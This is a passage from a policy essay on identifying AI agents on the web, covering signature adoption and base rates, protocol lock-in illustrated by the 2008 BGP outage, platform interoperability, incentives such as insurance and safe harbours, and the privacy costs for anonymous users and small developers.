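Someone who runs an agent at home may have no issuer to vouch for it. She can publish a key on her own domain and sign with it, but the signature is of little use to a website that doesn't recognize the domain. She may also be unable to join a list that websites already trust. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that operators must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policies and send enough traffic to qualify as a signed agent, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. An agent that books two holidays a year would send too little traffic to qualify. Visa's and Mastercard's schemes also require agents to register with a payment network, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

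Scammers don't want to be traced, so they will either stay out or register under a false identity. Whether a missing ID reveals anything depends on how many honest agents have one. Suppose 100 agents visit a hotel's website, and two of them are malicious and never show an ID. The more of the other 98 that show one, the more likely it is that an agent without an ID is malicious.

| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned honest agents | Malicious share of unsigned agents |
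|---|---|---|
| 10 of 98 | 88 | 2 of 90, or about 2% |
| 88 of 98 | 10 | 2 of 12, or about 17% |
| 97 of 98 | 1 | 2 of 3, or about 67% |

A business can infer almost nothing about an agent from a missing signature while few honest agents sign, but once nearly all of them do, it has good reason to ask an unsigned agent for a deposit or refuse its order.

This works only if the hotel knows which unsigned visitors are agents. If 900 people visit the same website, the two malicious agents are hidden among 903 unsigned visitors, so a missing signature is useless as a warning. Existing software may not help much. Rijo (2026) reports in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that six bot-detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents in a test by Resemble AI. The exact figures deserve little trust, because Resemble AI was promoting its own detector, which it said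 caught at least 98.8%, and it gave neither the sample size nor how often the detector mistakes people for agents. A hotel can avoid having to tell agents from people by requiring signatures in a separate agent channel.

### Lock-in and the 2008 YouTube outage

Wide adoption can also cause trouble, because it makes a weak protocol hard to replace. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which directs traffic between the separately run networks that make up the internet. Each network announces which internet addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on, but BGP itself gives them no way to check that it is true.

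In February 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad. Routers use the most specific route available, and the false route was more specific than YouTube's own, so networks around the world sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The site was unavailable for about two hours.

Engineers have since developed a partial fix. The owner of a block of addresses can sign a statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict it. But owners gain little from signing until other networks check the statements, which those networks gain little from doing until owners sign. In 2024, sixteen years after the outage, signed statements covered only about half of the internet's routes.

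Agent protocols could repeat this mistake. Under Agent2Agent, an agent's provider publishes an "agent card" that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that the protocol requires neither a signature on the card nor authentication before another agent connects. Optional security makes a protocol easier to adopt, but it lets thousands of companies build systems that would break if security became compulsory.

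Old protocol versions can linger too. The Model Context Protocol lets a server support old and new versions together but sets no date for retiring the old ones, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). A published retirement date would force some companies to update sooner than they want, but it would also give them time to prepare. A few large operators drove much of the early use of TLS 1.3, a newer version of the web's encryption protocol, and the companies that dominate agent traffic could do the same for a safer agent protocol.

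### Why a dominant firm may refuse to connect

Suppose one platform holds the ratings of 90% of booking agents and a rival holds the other 10%. If they agree to recognise each other's ratings, the rival's customers can use ten times as many ratings as before, while the larger platform's customers can use only about 11% more. Operators would also have less reason to stay with the larger platform. It may do better by refusing, even though users of both platforms would benefit from an agreement.

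A booking agent with thousands of good ratings on one platform would start from nothing on another. Chan and colleagues compare this lock-in to a restaurant that cannot transfer its Yelp profile to Google. Companies open their systems when they need partners, as Google did with Agent2Agent, but a company can share a messaging protocol and still keep its ratings and list of trusted agents to itself.

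Regulators can change this calculation. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals that request it. Chan and colleagues leave open whether similar rules could work for agent infrastructure. Rules for ratings would be harder to write than rules for messages, because a platform that accepted a rival's ratings would also import any fake ratings.

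### Ways to encourage adoption

| Lever | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better access for identified agents | A website allows signed agents more requests or better offers | An agent that already gets in unnoticed may not need them |
| Refusal of unidentified agents | A website blocks them or demands a deposit | The site may fail to detect them and may lose customers |
| Insurance terms | Operators with logs, IDs and working rollbacks pay lower premiums | Insurers have little data, and some operators won't buy insurance |
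| Procurement | Governments and large companies buy only agents that meet set standards | Agents sold to consumers may not change |
| Safe harbours | The law limits an operator's liability if it meets certain conditions | Victims may recover less, and operators may do only the minimum |
| Legal duties | Operators must identify themselves or answer complaints | Dishonest operators hide, and small ones may struggle to comply |

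The easiest way to start is to give better access to agents that identify themselves, since a website can do this without first detecting the ones that don't. For example, it could offer them a free trial. Cloudflare, quoted in Search Engine Journal, explains that such offers are hard to make to agents without a stable identity because one person can run dozens of them.

Refusing unidentified agents puts more pressure on operators but can cost a website more than it saves. If unsigned agents bring a hotel 100 bookings a month at a profit of $30 each and cause $500 in losses, blocking them all would cost the hotel $2,500 a month. Galilee, Papper and Galloni make this point in *Building an open Agentic Internet*: "Block it and you block your customer." A single hotel lacks Gmail's power over senders, so it would be wise to wait until most good agents sign before blocking those that don't.

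Insurance and procurement encourage adoption most effectively for business agents. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has reason to demand logs, and records from oversight layers could help it estimate how reliable an agent is. Chan and colleagues expect demand for certified agents to be high in government and in regulated areas such as health, where software often already has to meet quality standards. Suppliers that build signing and logging for those customers might then include both features in every product.

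Operators need a different incentive to run abuse desks, because the Harbour Inn has no reward to offer the booking firm. One model is US copyright law, which since 1998 has protected websites that host other people's uploads from damages if they register a contact for complaints and promptly remove infringing material after a valid complaint. A law on agents could similarly limit the liability of operators that publish a contact, pause agents after plausible complaints and keep logs. The inn would get a faster response but might recover less money, and operators worried about liability might also pause agents after false complaints.

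A safe harbour is valuable only to operators that expect to be sued. Bystanders often have weak claims for purely financial losses, so many operators could ignore it. A legal duty to answer urgent complaints would work better. Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps that markets and voluntary standards fail to close, though they make no policy recommendations. Unanswered complaints from bystanders seem to be one of those gaps.

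### If identification becomes compulsory in practice

Agent IDs could become unavoidable even if no law required them. If the main security companies, card networks and shops all demanded an ID, an agent without one could do little, and its user would have no official decision to appeal against.

Anonymous users would lose the most. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and reduce the expression of new ideas. An employee who sends an agent to research how to report her employer for fraud should not have to leave a record of her name. People who don't use agents could suffer too, because they may have to keep proving they are human, as Hadfield and colleagues point out.

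Small developers would face costs that large companies would barely notice. If registration and an abuse desk cost $50,000 a year, a company with ten million users would pay half a cent per user, and one with a thousand users would pay $50 per user. An open-source project may have no company to register. Anyone can copy and change its software, so the project cannot vouch for every copy, and scammers could use any signing key included in the public code.

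Some designs would reduce these harms. Hadfield and colleagues propose voluntary checks that grow stricter as the stakes rise, from confirming only that an identifier exists to asking about the agent's authority before a large payment. Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website act against one abusive account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users.

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would reveal less. A website that already knows a user, for example from past purchases, could issue a token that her agent presents on other sites as anonymous proof of good standing. Search Engine Journal reports that the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox are helping to develop PACT, and that it would give Cloudflare more control over agent infrastructure. PACT could help someone who runs an agent at home and has a long shopping history, but not someone who is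 new to the internet or avoids accounts for safety reasons.

Companies can sometimes require payment instead of an ID. A hotel that receives full, irreversible payment in advance hardly needs to know who runs the agent that booked the room. A deposit would also have discouraged the hundreds of false reservations at the Harbour Inn. Requiring payment would not protect a bank from an agent with stolen money, so a bank has a much stronger reason to insist on an ID than a hotel or a news site does.
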